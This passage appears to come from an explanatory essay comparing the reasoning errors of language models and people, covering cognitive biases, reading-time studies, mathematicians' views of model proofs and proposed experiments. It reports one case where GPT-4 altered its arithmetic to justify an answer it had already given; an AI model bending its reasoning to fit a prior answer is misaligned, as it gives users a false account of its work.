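| Anchoring | Let early information sway later judgments too much | Yes |
| Framing | Give different answers when the same facts have different wording | Yes |
| Confirmation bias | Favor information that fits earlier assumptions | Yes |
| Memory interference | Recall an old value instead of its update | Yes, but much less |
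| Reversal curse | Learn that A is B but fail to infer that B is A | Not in this simple form |
| Counting letters | Miscount, partly because they read tokens instead of letters | Not for this reason |
| Digits in arithmetic | Find the first digit of an answer more easily than the last | Probably the reverse |

The digits of a product are a clear example of a difference. To find the last digit of 47 × 83, a person needs only 7 × 3 = 21, which ends in 1. The first digit is harder, because rounding to 50 × 80 = 4,000 suggests a 4, but the answer is 3,901.

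Models and people may make the same mistake for different reasons, even where the last column has a "yes". Song and colleagues describe three sources of bias in models: human text, training on the preferences of biased human raters, and the model's design. As an example of the third, most language models process each word using only the words before it, which can make the order of information matter too much regardless of their training text. Order also sways people, although their brains don't have this design.

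The findings that models and people struggle with different reasoning are uncertain too. People find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards, so learning in one direction isn't unique to models. Psychologists also designed many of the tests to catch human mistakes, so researchers may have found more human-like failures simply because they looked for them. McCoy and colleagues recommend first studying a model on its own terms, then asking which of its behaviors resemble people's.

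They also give an example of a problem that can mislead people and models in different ways. A pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together, and the pen costs $2 less than the pencil. The pen costs 25 cents, but people who rush this kind of puzzle often just subtract and say 50 cents. GPT-4, which had to answer before explaining, said $1.25. In its explanation, it correctly calculated that the pencil costs $2.25, but then stated that 2.25 − 2 = 1.25. It couldn't erase its first answer, and it changed the arithmetic to fit.

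In mathematics, even a model's overall pattern of strengths can look unfamiliar. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter describes giving ChatGPT-5-Instant, a fast model from 2025, a problem for first-year students. The problem is to prove that among any n + 1 whole numbers from 1 to 2n + 1, two share no divisor except 1.

The model paired the numbers as {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, leaving 2n + 1 on its own. This is a good start, because neighbouring numbers share no divisor greater than 1. But the pairing doesn't help if someone chooses one number from each pair and the leftover number. In dozens of attempts, the model never handled this case correctly. It either forgot the leftover number or claimed that odd and even numbers never share such a divisor, although 9 and 6 are both divisible by 3. Yet it correctly outlined a proof about prime numbers that takes years of study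 to understand.

Vatter, a mathematics professor, doesn't see this pattern in students. They usually have to master the basics before they reach advanced number theory, while a model can learn from basic and advanced texts at once. A limit on performance also explains part of the failure. A slower version of the model seemed to begin with the same flawed proof, but it noticed the mistake, started again and usually succeeded.

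### What happens as models improve?

Reading times are a direct test of whether models and people have difficulty with different words. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare the probability a model gives each word with how long people take to read it. At first, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. According to Oh and Linzen, studies from around 2022 onwards found that better predictors matched them less well.

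Oh and Linzen's explanation is that these models have learned too many facts and retain too much of the text. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, at least 150,000 times as many. A model is therefore much better than a person at predicting the word "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in". It also has access to every earlier word, so it predicts repeated passages almost perfectly, while people forget them.

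Models predict only mild trouble with "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, but people often have to stop and start again. Limiting a model's access to earlier words has generally made its predictions more human-like, though at least one study complicates this result. Models trained on less text also match people better.

This is good evidence that models and people have different limits, because the match between them worsened as models improved and recovered when researchers restricted the models. But the studies measured how people read ordinary sentences. Following a proof also involves checking whether each step is justified, so a model could process every sentence without difficulty and still miss a gap in the argument.

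Limits common to models and people may still explain some of these difficulties. The survey reports that models, like people, get worse at combining facts as the number of steps grows. Interference between old and new information also affects models more than people, even though models can look back at both, so having a complete record of a text doesn't guarantee that a reader will pick the right item from it. This fits the idea that flexible reasoning causes interference, but it also shows that interference can limit one reasoner much more than another.

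### What mathematics are models good at?

In August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). Most of language models' famous results at the time were examples or counterexamples, such as the first "non-sofic" group, which group theorists had long wanted to find. Gowers doubts that models are especially good at finding examples, because almost any proof requires finding suitable objects or ideas.

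Gowers suggests that a model's real advantages are wide knowledge and speed, which allow it to make many failed attempts. These advantages suit some ways of finding an example, such as trying well-known objects one by one or choosing an object at random. Other ways need more judgment, such as making a guess, working out why it fails and using the failure to improve it. Gowers thinks people may have a better "nose" for whether they are making progress.

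Suppose a proof has 12 steps, with ten options at each. That makes a trillion possible paths, too many for most searches, but a person who can rule out eight options at every step has only 4,096 left. A model that can try a million paths doesn't need this skill for a six-step proof, so training may do little to develop it. If Gowers is right, models should do best on problems where a wide search helps, and people should keep an advantage longest on deep problems with many dead ends that look promising.

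Gowers's evidence in August was informal. Experts often reported that a model's approach was less original than it first seemed, and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, the model kept reducing them to supposedly narrower questions without making obvious progress.

The evidence since then is mixed. Models have proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. Neither result is a counterexample, so the pattern that prompted Gowers's question no longer holds. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took the equivalent of roughly a century of continuous work by a single agent, which looks like a very wide search. But a typical result in OpenAI's October release took only a few hours, which suggests that many problems didn't need such a search.

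Gowers expected models to improve quickly. He suggested that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem would be a sign that they had acquired a "nose". That solution used an unexpected method that other mathematicians soon took up. The Riemann proof may be as surprising, but mathematicians have to understand it before they can judge.

Different limits might also explain why OpenAI's formal proofs have few reusable lemmas. Griffiths's point about communication may help here, because people have to pass on their results in writing, while an agent can often prove a fact again with little compute. Griffiths also says that people set intermediate goals because they can't plan all the way to the end. Experts in the board game Go have found some AI moves alien because they couldn't see what goal the moves served. This difference in planning may explain the lack of reusable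 lemmas less well, because OpenAI's proofs contain many intermediate claims, so the agents seem to set goals too.

### Which explanation fits which finding?

| Finding | Best explanation so far | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Models and people give the same wrong answers about everyday events | Experience | Models may have copied the mistakes from people |
| GPT-4 and o1 did better when the answer was common text | Experience | People haven't done the same tasks |
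| Models write more on problems that take people longer | Common limits | Longer questions take both more effort |
| Models and students fail different exam questions | Different limits | They may reason alike but know different things |
| Better models match reading times less well | Different limits | The studies used ordinary sentences |
| Models share wrong answers with each other | Experience, from similar training text | Tempting options and wrong answer keys also raise agreement |
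| Some reasoning traces contain strange wording | Different limits, because training rewards only the answer | Some of the wording may be a leftover habit |

Inheritance isn't the best explanation of any row, mainly because it is hard to separate from experience. Researchers could separate the two by training a small model on program-generated stories about an imaginary world, with no faulty reasoning in them. If the model still reasons badly when a problem conflicts with what usually happens in that world, experience alone can produce content effects. Researchers could then add common human fallacies to the stories to see how many more errors a model inherits.

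Researchers could separate common limits from different ones by testing people and models on logic problems that require using between two and eight facts at once, with equally familiar content. Some people would work in their heads and others on paper. Some models would answer immediately, some would write out their reasoning, and some could look back at only the last few sentences. The order of difficulty should be much the same for every group if common limits matter most. If different limits matter most, the order should differ between people and models, but become more similar when people have paper or models can look back at less text.

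As a further experiment, Gowers suggests penalising a model during training for exploring too many dead ends or taking the answer from the literature. If it then solves different problems from a model rewarded only for correct answers, the incentive to search widely was part of the cause. Researchers could also give mathematicians both models' proofs of the same theorems, to test whether a model that has to search more like a person writes proofs that people find easier to follow.
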